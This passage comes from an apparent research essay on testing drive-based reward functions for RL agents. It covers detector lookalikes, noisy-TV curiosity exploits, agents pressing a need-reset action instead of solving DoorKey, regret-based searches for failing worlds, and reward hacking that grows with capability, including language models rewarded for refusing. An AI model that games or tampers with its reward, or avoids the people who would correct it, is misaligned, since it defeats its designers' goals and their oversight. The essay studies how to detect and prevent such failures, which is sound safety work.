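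| Feeding the detector a lookalike | The agent puts food into the mouth of a statue | The detector reports a meal, but no companion ate |
| Tampering with the need or the signal | The agent presses a switch that adds a meal to the reward program's tally | Reward arrives, but the detector reported nothing |

A more accurate detector would stop the agent from feeding the statue. It wouldn't prevent farming, because the detector already identifies the meals correctly, and it wouldn't help against a switch that bypasses the detector.

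The boundary between exploiting lookalikes and tampering isn't always sharp. Everitt and colleagues count it as tampering if an agent changes how the reward function's inputs relate to the world, for instance by taping a picture of a diamond to its own camera. An agent that merely goes to a place where the reward is too high is gaming the function without tampering. So feeding a statue that was already there is gaming, but it's less clear how to classify the case where the agent carves the statue itself.

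### A television with a remote control

As mentioned earlier, an agent can keep earning curiosity bonuses based on prediction error from anything random. Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested this weakness in a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms (*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, 2018). The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned 1 point for reaching it. It never found the goal without a curiosity bonus, but with one it typically learned to get there every time.

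The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

The television can seem novel even when the agent has nothing left to learn about it. If the bonus is −log(probability of what the agent sees next) and there are 30 equally likely channels, even an agent with a perfect model of the television earns log 30, or about 3.4 points, per channel change. It earns nothing for walking down a corridor it can predict perfectly, so it earns more by changing channels than by walking through rooms it knows.

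*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes several attempts to fix this. The earliest rewarded a fall in prediction error over time, so that a television the agent can't learn to predict gives no reward. Another measures errors only in features the agent can affect. This excludes a television that changes by itself, but not one with a remote control, because the agent can change the channel. A designer who tested this method only on a television without a remote would wrongly conclude that it was safe. Counting visits reliably avoided noisy televisions in MiniGrid, but it isn't feasible in many worlds with huge numbers of distinct situations.

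### A reward that nobody can farm for profit

The television can give reward forever, so an obvious remedy is to limit how much reward a drive can give. Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving*, a preprint from November 2026, tested whether a limit is enough. Its agents have the three needs described earlier, for new views, pick-ups and doors. Each need starts an episode at 0.5, so the drive D, the sum of their squares, starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

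As with a single need, gains and losses cancel over an episode, so without discounting the total is at most 0.75. Discounting later rewards by γ doesn't raise this limit. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and D₃ are its values after each of three steps, then

total = D₀ − (1 − γ)D₁ − γ(1 − γ)D₂ − γ²D₃ ≤ 0.75

because D is never negative. Longer episodes work the same way. Metoyer also gave some agents a reset action that sets all three needs to zero. Pressing it on the first step earns the full 0.75 points immediately, but it can't raise the limit, because it only makes the next D equal to 0.

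An agent that never solves the task therefore earns at most 0.75 points. In DoorKey, solving the task on step *t* earns another 1 − 0.9*t*/640 points. The median shortest solution took 17 steps, which earns 0.98 points, or about 0.83 after discounting by 1 per cent a step. An agent can press the reset, collect its 0.75 points and then solve the task.

Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task after the experiments. With needs growing by 1/160 a step, the shortest solution in DoorKey earned at least 1.42 points on every layout without using the reset, and at least 1.48 with one press at the start. The shortest path sometimes earned less than 0.75 only with the fastest growth, 1/20 a step, but a solution with one extra drop and pick-up of the key always earned more than that. The calculation shows that the reward function doesn't favour giving up on the task, although it assumes an agent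 that can see the whole map, and the trained agents saw only a 7 by 7 view.

### Satisfied agents that didn't solve the task

The agents learned with PPO, the actor-critic method used in Metoyer's search for drives. Each trained for two million steps and counted as solving the task if it succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes near the end of training. The second task was a small version of KeyCorridor, in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. "Normalised" means that the program rescaled the learning signals in each small batch to the same spread, as is common in PPO.

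| Task and growth of needs per step | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160, normalised | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160, not normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40, normalised | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40, not normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160, normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey, 71 of 80 agents solved the task without the reset, but only 2 of 80 did with it. When Metoyer removed the drive and kept normalisation on, 11 of 20 agents solved the task. The drive therefore helped a lot when agents could satisfy its needs only by acting on the world, but it was worse than no drive when they could satisfy them by pressing the reset.

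The DoorKey agents with the reset picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes, but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent. They usually wandered until the episode was nearly over. Their needs stayed low, and they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum drive reward, even after discounting, but their total return was less than half that of the best solutions.

The agents did not press the reset compulsively, the way the rats pressed their lever. In all four DoorKey settings, their choices overall were almost as varied as random ones. When the needs grew more slowly, the agents pressed the reset on 6.1 per cent of steps with normalisation and 9.6 per cent without, less often than the 14.3 per cent for random choices. When the needs grew faster, they pressed it more often than chance, on 27 per cent of steps with normalisation and 19 per cent without. Metoyer calls the failure wireheading,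 but also describes it more cautiously as PPO failing to learn the task while its rate of pressing adjusts to how fast the needs grow.

### Farming without profit

Some agents without the reset learned to farm, and more did so when their needs grew faster. In DoorKey with normalisation, no agent farmed at a growth rate of 1/160 per step. Four of 20 did at 1/60, 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30.

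At 1/20, agents that kept trying to pick up and drop the key for all 640 steps lost between 1.27 and 1.54 points per episode from the drive. They kept the need to pick things up low while the other two needs rose close to their maximum. This farming disappeared when Metoyer turned normalisation off, and in KeyCorridor it appeared only briefly during training.

When each event earned a fixed bonus, all 20 agents repeatedly triggered events to collect it, even without normalisation. They picked things up about 297 times per episode and earned 77 points. This was the simpler problem described earlier, a loophole in the reward function itself. The cap closed that loophole, but it couldn't ensure that agents would learn the profitable behaviour.

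### The predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of four rounds of experiments and later grouped them into 23 hypotheses. Nine were not supported. (The dates on which Metoyer locked the predictions are self-reported, unlike those for the later search.)

Four of the nine concerned farming. A formula combining the growth rate, the discount factor and the bonus size didn't predict how many agents would farm. Bigger bonuses didn't increase farming in the way Metoyer expected, and farming didn't carry over to KeyCorridor. Starting some agents in the goal's room early in training also made no difference: 10 of 20 farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without this help. Metoyer had thought that agents might farm because they hadn't yet found the goal.

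Badly chosen labels undermined the tests of two more predictions. The first was that agents rewarded only once for each event would not farm. A rule that counted more than five repeats as farming labelled all ten of these agents as farmers, although a replay showed that they were only prolonging their episodes. The second was that normalisation would make more agents press the reset repeatedly. Every agent passed the threshold of five presses per episode, with or without normalisation, but the threshold was too low, since a random agent would press the reset about 91 times in a full-length episode.

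The last three predictions were that growing needs would make agents learn faster, that agents would keep pressing the reset even when doing so lost them 0.1 points, and that many agents would partly learn the task before losing it. Of the 77 agents that reached the goal and later failed, only 7 had partly learned to reach it before failing. Half of the agents with the reset had reached the goal by about step 27,000 of two million, so most of them must have reached it by chance without learning from it.

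### Would a planner make the same mistake?

These results show that a reward can ruin learning even if it is limited and its best strategy is a good one. Metoyer's untested explanation is that an almost random agent with the reset is already nearly satisfied, because it presses about once every seven steps and a need grows only from 0 to 0.044 in that time. Picking up the key then earns about 0.002 points, compared with at least 0.25 for a first pick-up without the reset. As with the searched reward, the drive no longer guides the agent to the key and mostly teaches it when to press. The reward for reaching the goal is large but rare, and the frequent small rewards from pressing may drown it out.

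This is a failure of the learner, because the reward function gives more reward for solving the task. A brain-like planner might avoid it. Once it had reached the goal a few times, it could compare "press, then wander" with "press, then fetch the key and go to the goal" before acting. PPO can't make this comparison because it has no model to plan with.

But the planner's value function also learns from rewards. If it learned mainly from thousands of presses and a handful of successes, it might undervalue the goal too. Planning could even make tampering worse when tampering is the best strategy, since a planner could find a well-hidden switch that a random agent would never reach. Olds and Milner's rats had brains that can plan, and they still kept pressing the lever. However, the brain stimulation had no equivalent of Metoyer's cap, so the rats are better evidence about unlimited signals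 than about limited ones.

The easiest way to find out would be to repeat the DoorKey experiment with a model-based agent. Varying how strongly PPO encourages random choices would also be worthwhile, because Metoyer used only one setting and the failed agents behaved almost randomly.

### Putting a price on the exploit

Metoyer also charged the agents for each press. These runs used DoorKey with normalisation and needs growing by 1/160 a step.

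| Price per press | Solved | Share of steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 | – |

A penalty of 0.1 for using the reset was enough to get every agent to solve the task, although they learned more slowly than agents without a reset. The first press is still worth 0.75 points, but it adds very little for an agent that solves the task, because that agent satisfies most of its needs on the way. Metoyer calculated that in a simplified version of the task, a perfect agent gains only about 0.012 points from the reset and should stop using it once the penalty reaches about that amount.

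The learners needed a larger penalty per press than a perfect agent would. One possible reason is that an almost random agent presses about 91 times in a full episode, so it loses 0.91 points at the smaller penalty and 9.1 at the larger one. Only the 9.1-point loss is large compared with everything else the agent can earn. Metoyer didn't test any penalties in between.

Penalising tampering requires the program to detect it, so an exploit the designer doesn't know about goes unpenalised. Detection is easy in MiniGrid because tampering is a single named action, but a designer who can identify the action could usually just remove it. A penalty is more useful when the action also has a legitimate purpose. For example, if an agent has to open its own control panel for repairs, penalising every opening might discourage it from resetting its needs while it is there.

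### Several detectors

A designer could also require several detectors to agree before the drive gives a reward. Suppose each of three detectors wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the objects in a world, and their errors are independent. Out of 10,000 objects, about 500 will pass one particular detector by mistake, 25 will pass a particular pair, and one or two will pass all three. An agent that explores widely may still need only one such object to exploit the drive. If each detector also recognises 90 per cent of real meals, only about 73 per cent will pass all three, so the drive will often fail to reward the companion's real meals.

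Three image classifiers trained on the same pictures are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Combining different kinds of evidence would work better, such as seeing the food disappear, hearing the companion eat and noticing that it stops asking for food. A statue might pass the first check but would be less likely to pass the others.

Metoyer didn't test this defence. It wouldn't help against the reset, because the reset changes the needs directly, regardless of how many detectors for keys and doors agree. Extra detectors also can't stop an agent from farming real meals.

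### The race between an agent and its detector

A learned detector starts with examples collected earlier, often when the agent was clumsy and had seen little of the world. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that those examples don't cover. It also learns to return to the situations that give the most reward, including any that the detector scores too highly. The detector's average accuracy on old data can therefore stay high while a growing share of the agent's reward comes from the detector's mistakes.

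A designer who retrains the detector on recent data has to correct its errors faster than the agent learns to exploit them. Suppose that at first, in one of every 1,000 meals the detector reports, the agent is really feeding a statue. Feeding statues is easier than feeding companions, so this share doubles every 10,000 steps and reaches about half after 90,000 steps. If the designer checks a sample and retrains the detector every 100,000 steps, the correction comes after the agent has learned to prefer statues.

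After 20,000 steps, statues make up only 0.4 per cent of reported meals. A designer who checks a random sample of 100 meals at that point has about a one in three chance of finding a statue, rising to 86 per cent with a sample of 500. Catching the exploit early therefore takes many labels as well as frequent retraining. Once the detector rejects statues, the agent might next discover a puppet, which won't be in the data either.

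An agent keeps searching for mistakes in a frozen detector, and those mistakes no longer get corrected. Freezing the agent's values as well would stop the search, but the agent could then learn nothing new about what is worth doing. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls it too crude to stop all updates to an agent's values at a set time, and mentions blocking only certain kinds of updates in certain situations. A designer could try this by blocking learning from any reward that a second detector flags as suspicious, although the second detector could also make mistakes.

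If a detector keeps learning, the agent can also influence what it learns. For example, if human feedback trains the detector, the agent might learn to avoid the people who would correct it. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent according to the feedback people would have given if it had followed a fixed, cautious policy. The agent then can't gain by manipulating the feedback. But they point out that the agent may also ignore corrections people would not have made under that policy. A correction about the statue could have no effect if the cautious agent would never have found it.

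### Judging a plan by present values

Some agents could avoid tampering because of how they choose plans. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a reason to rewrite its reward function if doing so will bring it more reward. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that instead scores imagined futures with its present reward function. If that function gives points only for diamonds, the agent has no reason to change it to reward rocks as well, because a future with more rocks doesn't score any higher under the present function.

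One example is a small grid on which the designer wants the agent to collect diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain squares changes the rewards. An ordinary agent that acts optimally uses those squares to make both rocks and diamonds valuable, then collects both. An agent that uses its present reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later actions, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If such an agent instead plans as though its later actions will still follow the present reward function, it has no reason to tamper or to avoid the correction, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

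The second kind of planning removes the incentive only if the reward function depends on the state of the world and doesn't affect the world except through the agent's actions. The argument is theoretical, and Everitt and colleagues leave testing practical versions to later work.

It also doesn't cover Metoyer's reset, which changes the needs that the reward function takes as input but not the function itself. A plan that begins with a press therefore also scores 0.75 points under the present reward function. For this kind of tampering, Everitt and colleagues discuss rewards based on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond to its camera can still know that no diamond is there, and the reward function can use that knowledge. In DoorKey, the designer would have to reward beliefs about keys and doors instead of changes in a resettable counter.

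This is close to Byrnes's non-behaviorist rewards and has the same difficulty, which is that the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may learn to think in ways the function misreads. A brain-like agent might get some protection from judging plans by its learned values, as people do when they refuse to try an addictive drug. But if it tries the reset and its value function learns from the result, its values may change. A young agent with a strong drive to explore would probably try the reset long before it had learned a reason not to.

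### A test that random behaviour can't pass

The experimenter should first write a short script for each exploit: one that triggers the event repeatedly to collect reward, one that triggers the detector with a lookalike, and one that tampers with the detector. Running these scripts shows whether the exploits work and how much reward they earn. The experimenter can then compare them with a script that does what the designer wants. If an exploit earns more, the reward function needs fixing. If the wanted behaviour earns more and trained agents still don't learn it, the problem is in the learning algorithm.

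The main test needs three groups of 20 agents for each exploit. One group has only the task reward, and the other two also have the drive. The exploit works in one of the drive groups, while in the other the same object or action is present but earns no reward. With the companion, for example, the first drive group could have a lookalike statue that the detector accepts, and the second a statue that it rejects. An untrained random agent provides a further comparison.

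Rarely using the exploit shouldn't be enough for an agent to pass. Metoyer's failed agents often pressed the reset less than a random agent would. The rate of presses per step can also make a perfect agent look like a failed one. If it presses once and then solves DoorKey in 17 steps, it spends about 6 per cent of its steps pressing, roughly the same as the failed agents. The number of presses per episode is no better as a measure, because agents that fail have much longer episodes. Metoyer's later test of a reward found by search had this problem too.

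A drive should therefore have to meet both of these conditions, with the exact numbers fixed before training:

1. With the exploit working, at least 18 of 20 agents achieve the designer's objective in 90 per cent of episodes, on a task where random agents almost never do.
2. Those agents use the exploit no more often per episode than the agents for which it earns nothing, apart from a small margin chosen in advance.

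The first condition rules out agents that have learned nothing. It is also hard to meet by luck, since a design whose agents succeed 70 per cent of the time would have only about a 4 per cent chance of getting at least 18 successes out of 20. The second condition rules out agents that do the task but also tamper. Their tampering may be harmless in DoorKey, but their success isn't evidence that the drive resists tampering.

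By this standard, Metoyer's reward fails when there is no penalty for resetting. With a penalty of 0.1 it meets the first condition, but 7 of the 20 agents still pressed at least once per episode, so it would probably fail the second. With a penalty of 1 it meets both. The experimenter should also report how quickly the agents learned, since even the successful penalties slowed learning. A colleague should add one lookalike that nobody used while designing the detector.

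## Searching for environments in which a drive fails

A lookalike that a colleague adds by hand tests one world out of the huge number an agent might meet. Random layouts cover more of them, but they rarely reveal rare failures. If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of layouts, then

P(no failure in *n* random layouts) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An agent that fails in a fraction *p* of layouts has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of passing *n* random ones, which is about 0.05 for *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300. If an agent passes 300 random layouts, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that it fails in fewer than about 1 per cent of all layouts. The bound is roughly 3/*n*, so we need about 30,000 random layouts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one in 10,000.

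*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) shows how random testing can miss rare failures, using a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. A typical trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the agent's entire training. Of 50 versions saved during one agent's training, 36 never fell in random testing, so it couldn't show which of those 36 was the most reliable.

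They concentrated on starting positions where a fall was likely. The agent had fallen much more often early in training, so they used those falls to train a network that predicts risk. The tester draws many ordinary starting positions, runs only the one the network rates riskiest, and repeats. This typically found a fall after 33 episodes. Rerunning the exact positions that had caused falls in training was less reliable, as one agent had learned to handle all of them but still fell from others. Using the network works only if the finished agent fails in similar ways to its earlier versions, which is doubtful for a social drive. An agent that fails to feed its companion early in training may simply be clumsy at foraging, while a skilled agent may fail because it has found a loophole in the drive.

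### A program that builds difficult worlds

An experimenter can also have a program, the generator, build the worlds. The search repeats four steps:

1. The generator proposes a world by choosing where to put the walls, food and companions.
2. The agent acts in that world, usually several times.
3. A score measures how badly the agent did.
4. The generator adjusts its choices to make high-scoring worlds more likely.

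The obvious way to score the generator is by how little reward the agent earns, but the generator can then score well by building environments in which no agent could earn any. We can't learn anything about an agent's goals from its failure in such an environment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested this score in mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. In most runs, walls cut off the cheese in about 80 per cent of the mazes that the search kept, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary random mazes.

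Regret solves this problem by comparing the agent with the best possible policy for the same world:

regret = best possible return in this world − agent's return in this world

Suppose the cheese is worth 1 point, discounted by 0.1 per cent per step, and is 20 steps away. The best return is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98, so an agent that ignores the cheese has a regret of 0.98. If the cheese is unreachable, the best return and the regret are both 0, so the generator gains nothing by making such a world.

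### Estimating the best possible return

In a complicated world, nobody knows the best possible return. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) estimates it with a second agent, called the antagonist. The method, PAIRED, also has a generator that makes the worlds and the agent being trained, called the protagonist. Both agents try each world several times, and the estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The generator and antagonist learn to increase this gap, while the protagonist learns to reduce it.

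The generator earns the most reward from worlds that the helper can solve and the protagonist can't. If quick solutions earn more, the generator also gains by making those worlds easy for the helper, so the worlds start simple and become harder as the protagonist improves. After training on small grids, Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonists in two difficult mazes designed by a person. PAIRED agents solved one in 40 per cent of trials and the other in 18 per cent. Agents whose generator had only minimised their reward solved them in 10 and 0 per cent of trials, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither.

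PAIRED's estimate of regret depends on how well its helper agent performs. If neither agent can solve a world, the estimated regret is 0 even if a solution exists. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that PAIRED can approximate regret badly, and that training a fresh agent for every world, as a method called FARR does, takes a lot of computation.

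Later methods keep a store of difficult worlds. Robust prioritized level replay (PLR⊥) draws random worlds, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest regret for further training. ACCEL also makes small changes to stored worlds, such as moving a wall, and keeps the new versions if their regret is high. Both methods can estimate the best possible return in a world without a helper, by using the highest return the agent has achieved there.

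Researchers are still looking for better scores. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) works on better estimates of regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead selects worlds that the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. This criterion makes sense for training, but it would be a poor one for a safety test because it would skip worlds in which the agent always fails.

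These methods were built to train agents, but an experimenter can also use them to test a finished agent by stopping its learning and letting only the generator and any helper keep learning.

### Regret and wrong goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, applied regret to agents that learn the wrong goal. Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 points on average, so ordinary training barely penalises it. But its regret in the remaining maze is close to 1, so a generator that searches for high-regret mazes will produce more like that one.

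Training an agent to minimize its worst-case regret is known as minimax regret. In theory, if an agent's regret is at most ε in every possible world, its average return is within ε of the best achievable for any mixture of those worlds. An agent with low worst-case regret therefore can't be ignoring the cheese in any large share of them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze. They varied the share of training mazes that could reveal a wrong goal, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Each agent trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in the task with chests.

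| Intended goal | Wrong goal that usually worked in training | Share of revealing mazes needed with random training |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Go to the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Go to a dish that usually holds the cheese | About 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The mazes were small enough for the researchers to calculate regret exactly. With exact regret, ACCEL prevented the wrong goal in all three tasks, even when only one maze in 100,000 could reveal it. In the task with the dish, when such mazes were rarest, 1.5 billion steps of random training were less effective than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

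Estimated regret was less reliable. In the task with chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random training. The revealing mazes had few chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high return there by chance, and the method underestimated the highest possible return. Someone testing a drive could make the same mistake. If no agent has ever fed a companion in some world, the search will score that world as if feeding were impossible there and pass over it.

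The experiments also assumed that the reward was correct in the revealing mazes. Reaching the cheese earned a point wherever the cheese was. We can't assume this when we are testing the reward function itself, because an agent can have zero regret, calculated from the drive's reward, while its companion starves.

### A score for drives

The generator should therefore look for worlds where the agent earns a lot from the drive but does badly by the designer's objective. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines a similar gap for each situation and action, subtracting the true reward from the reward the agent learns from. But drive points and hours without hunger have different units, so a drive test needs to put both on a common scale first:

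D = (agent's drive reward − drive reward for doing nothing) / (best possible drive reward − drive reward for doing nothing)

O = the same fraction, calculated from the designer's objective

**score = D − O**

The score is 1 if the agent earns the maximum drive reward but achieves no more of the designer's objective than an agent that does nothing. It is 0 if the agent does equally well on both. If doing nothing already earns the maximum drive reward, D counts as 1 for any agent that earns it. The search should leave out worlds where even the best policy achieves barely more of the objective than doing nothing. Otherwise the generator could raise the score by locking up all the food.

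The experimenter can estimate the two best values by training one helper on the drive reward and another on the objective. Training two new helpers for each of 1,000 worlds in Craftax-Coop would take about 72 days on one graphics processor, at 52 minutes a run. Training one pair across all the worlds, as PAIRED does with its helper, would take much less computing time.

The search also needs a way to score the objective in every generated world. A program can do this for hunger by reading the companion's food level from the simulator's memory. Other objectives are harder to score. For example, to check whether the agent misleads its companion, a program needs some record of what the companion believes. People could judge a hundred generated worlds by watching recordings, but not a hundred thousand. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers the partial solution of planting exploits in an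 environment in a form that a program can reliably detect. For example, a statue could have a counter that records every attempt to feed it, though the counter would miss any exploit that nobody planted.

The scoring program can have loopholes too, and the search can exploit them as readily as it exploits faults in the drive. If dead companions don't count as hungry, the generator may never treat a companion's death as a failure. An experimenter should watch recordings of some low-scoring worlds as well as the worst ones.

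### Five worlds for a sympathy drive

The drive described earlier subtracts 0.1 points for each step on which a predictor classifies a companion as starving. In this example, the predictor relies on seeing a companion beg. A run lasts 100 steps and food is 10 steps away, so the agent loses 1 point if it feeds the companion promptly and 10 if it does nothing. The designer wants the agent to feed starving companions as soon as possible.

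The generator can vary who is visible by adding a wall for the agent to stand behind. It can vary who is in distress by including a well-fed companion that begs and a thin, starving one that doesn't. It can also add wax fruit that companions mistake for food, so that they stop begging but keep starving. In the first four worlds below, the agent does whatever earns the most drive reward. In the last world, the agent has learned to feed only red companions.

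| World | What the agent does | Drive reward | D | O | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room, one starving companion | Fetches food | −1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wall 4 steps away | Stands behind the wall | −0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wax fruit 2 steps away | Gives the companion wax fruit | −0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Full companion begs, starving one doesn't, food for one | Feeds the full companion | −1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
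| Open room, starving companion is blue | Wanders about | −10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three scores of 1 indicate faults in the drive. The blue companion also starves, but the score does not reflect this because the agent earns no more than it would by doing nothing. In this case the drive rewards the right behaviour, but the agent has learned the wrong goal. To find such cases, the experimenter should run a second search with 1 − O as the score. This search will also find faults in the drive, and D distinguishes the two kinds of failure.

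The world with the full beggar is a fair test only if the agent can see that the other companion is thin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that when an agent can't tell two worlds apart, even the best policy may have regret, because it has to act before it knows which world it is in. The helpers should therefore receive the same observations as the agent, or the search will keep finding worlds where the agent fails only because it can't see through walls.

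An experimenter could check these few worlds by hand, but a search becomes useful when the distances also vary. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step it walks to the wall or to food, so it hides whenever the wall is closer than the food. If the food is 10 steps away and the generator moves the wall from 12 steps to 9, the score jumps from 0 to 1. The score at 12 steps gives no indication that a failure is close.

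A smoother measure is how much more drive reward the agent would get from hiding than from feeding:

margin = 0.1 × (steps to food − steps to wall)

This rises gradually from −0.2 to 0.1 as the wall moves closer. The experimenter can calculate it without training an agent, using two short scripts, one that hides and one that feeds. It makes sense to search with such scripts first, because they take little compute, and then test trained agents in the worst worlds. But scripts cover only strategies that somebody has thought of, so finding others still requires a search with trained agents.

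### What a search can miss

A search can find only worlds that its generator can build. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed this by changing which edits ACCEL could make. In the main experiments, its edits could move walls and the mouse but not the cheese, so it could copy revealing mazes but never create one from an ordinary maze. When they allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal even though the original training mazes included no revealing ones. Similarly, Metoyer's search for drives could not select against a reset action that its worlds didn't contain. If a generator always places exactly one companion, the search will never find a world in which an agent starves one companion to feed another.

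Retraining on the failures can help an agent that feeds only red companions, but the agent may just learn the particular worlds that the search found, as Uesato and colleagues' humanoid did with its old falls. A designer who repairs the drive can also overfit. Penalising the agent for standing behind walls would deal with the second world in the table, but the agent could then turn its back instead. The final test should therefore use a different generator, ideally written by someone who hasn't seen the earlier failures.

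Some failures occur only in unrealistic environments. Suppose the search finds that an agent neglects its companion in a room with 40 statues. The experimenter can remove the statues one at a time. The fault is probably important if the agent still fails with one statue left, but it may not be if the agent fails only with all 40. However, an agent that can carve statues could fill a room with them itself, so it might often be in an environment that rarely occurs naturally.

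Failures also differ in how much harm they do. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that showing a reward can be hacked does not tell us whether the resulting behaviour is good or bad, let alone catastrophic. A score of 0.3 might mean that the companion eats a little late or that it occasionally dies, so the experimenter should report what happened to the companion along with the score.

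It is possible to estimate how common a failure is from a search, provided that the experimenter knows how much more often the search draws each kind of world than ordinary sampling would. Each failure then counts in proportion to

weight = probability of this world in ordinary sampling / probability of this world in the search

Suppose a wall is close to the companion in 1 in 10,000 ordinary worlds but in half of the searched worlds. If the agent fails in 300 of 1,000 searched worlds, all with such a wall, each failure has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is 300 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 6 in 100,000. Using this method with their risk predictor, Uesato and colleagues needed about 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate reliably to within a factor of three, compared with 510,000 for random testing. The estimate can be far too low if the agent fails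 in some kind of world that the search hardly ever draws.

### Reporting a search that found nothing

The 3/*n* rule does not apply to a guided search, because the search does not choose its worlds at random. It might try 30,000 variations on one room and never try a different room. To bound the failure rate, the experimenter needs a separate set of randomly drawn worlds, and the bound will apply only to that method of drawing worlds and to the agents tested. Agents trained on the same drive can turn out very differently, so the search should cover several of them.

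A search may find nothing because it is weak. As with tests for hidden goals, the experimenter can check this by running the search on drives with planted faults. Finding nothing in the real drive is reassuring only if the same search finds most of the planted faults. Comparing it with a random search on the same budget would show whether the generator helped at all. The report should also give the highest score found, since a search that reached 0.4 when the threshold for failure was 0.5 should be run for longer.

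*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems exploited flaws in their objectives, recommends that newly designed objectives "should remain untrusted even after extensive experimentation". A careful report on the sympathy drive might read: "We searched 50,000 worlds with up to three companions, movable walls and wax fruit, using ten trained agents. No world scored above 0.2. The same search found eight of the ten faults we planted. Each agent also passed 3,000 random worlds, so its failure rate in worlds drawn this way is probably below 0.1 per cent. The generator could not build worlds in which companions lie to each other or the agent can alter its own predictor."

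## Judging whether a result holds for larger and more capable agents

A report like this covers only the ten agents the experimenters trained. A brain-like AGI would have a much larger network, a learning algorithm that nobody has invented yet, and a broad model of the world to plan with. It might also know that people test AI systems. Each of these differences casts doubt on different sandbox results, so we discuss them separately.

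### More capacity

Extra capacity mainly casts doubt on results where a small agent showed no exploit, since the agent may have been unable to learn one. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine flawed reward functions across four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, a diabetic patient's blood sugar and the video game Riverraid. Agents were trained on the flawed rewards and scored separately on the true objective. Within each simulation, the largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

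With five of the nine rewards, the more capable agents did worse on the true objective, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the reward was for high average speed. Smaller agents joined the motorway and slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped on the ramp. Stopping can raise the average speed. Suppose ten cars all travel at 50 km/h if the agent's car joins. If it stops, the other nine travel at 60 km/h and the average rises to 54 km/h, but the agent's car never completes its journey.

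Someone who had tested only the smaller agents would have seen every one of them join the motorway. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety. They also found that reward and objective usually remained positively correlated in the behaviour of agents that exploited the reward, so a good correlation in a small agent is weak evidence of safety.

Size was only one of the abilities they varied. Finer control of the car lowered the true score in traffic, and so did longer training in Riverraid, after an initial period of improvement. But greater ability sometimes helped. When the Riverraid reward was for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger agents flew better and also scored more points in the ordinary game. (Some agents instead found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.)

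More recent experiments with language models have had more mixed results. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, using a reward that checked only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusing. A stronger model classified 42.6 per cent of the outputs as reward hacking at 2 billion parameters, but only 18.3 per cent at 32 billion. It still rated 54.9 per cent of the largest model's answers as worse than its answers before reinforcement learning. A reward that also checked the content of the answer cut the hacking rates to 25.5 and 11.9 per cent.

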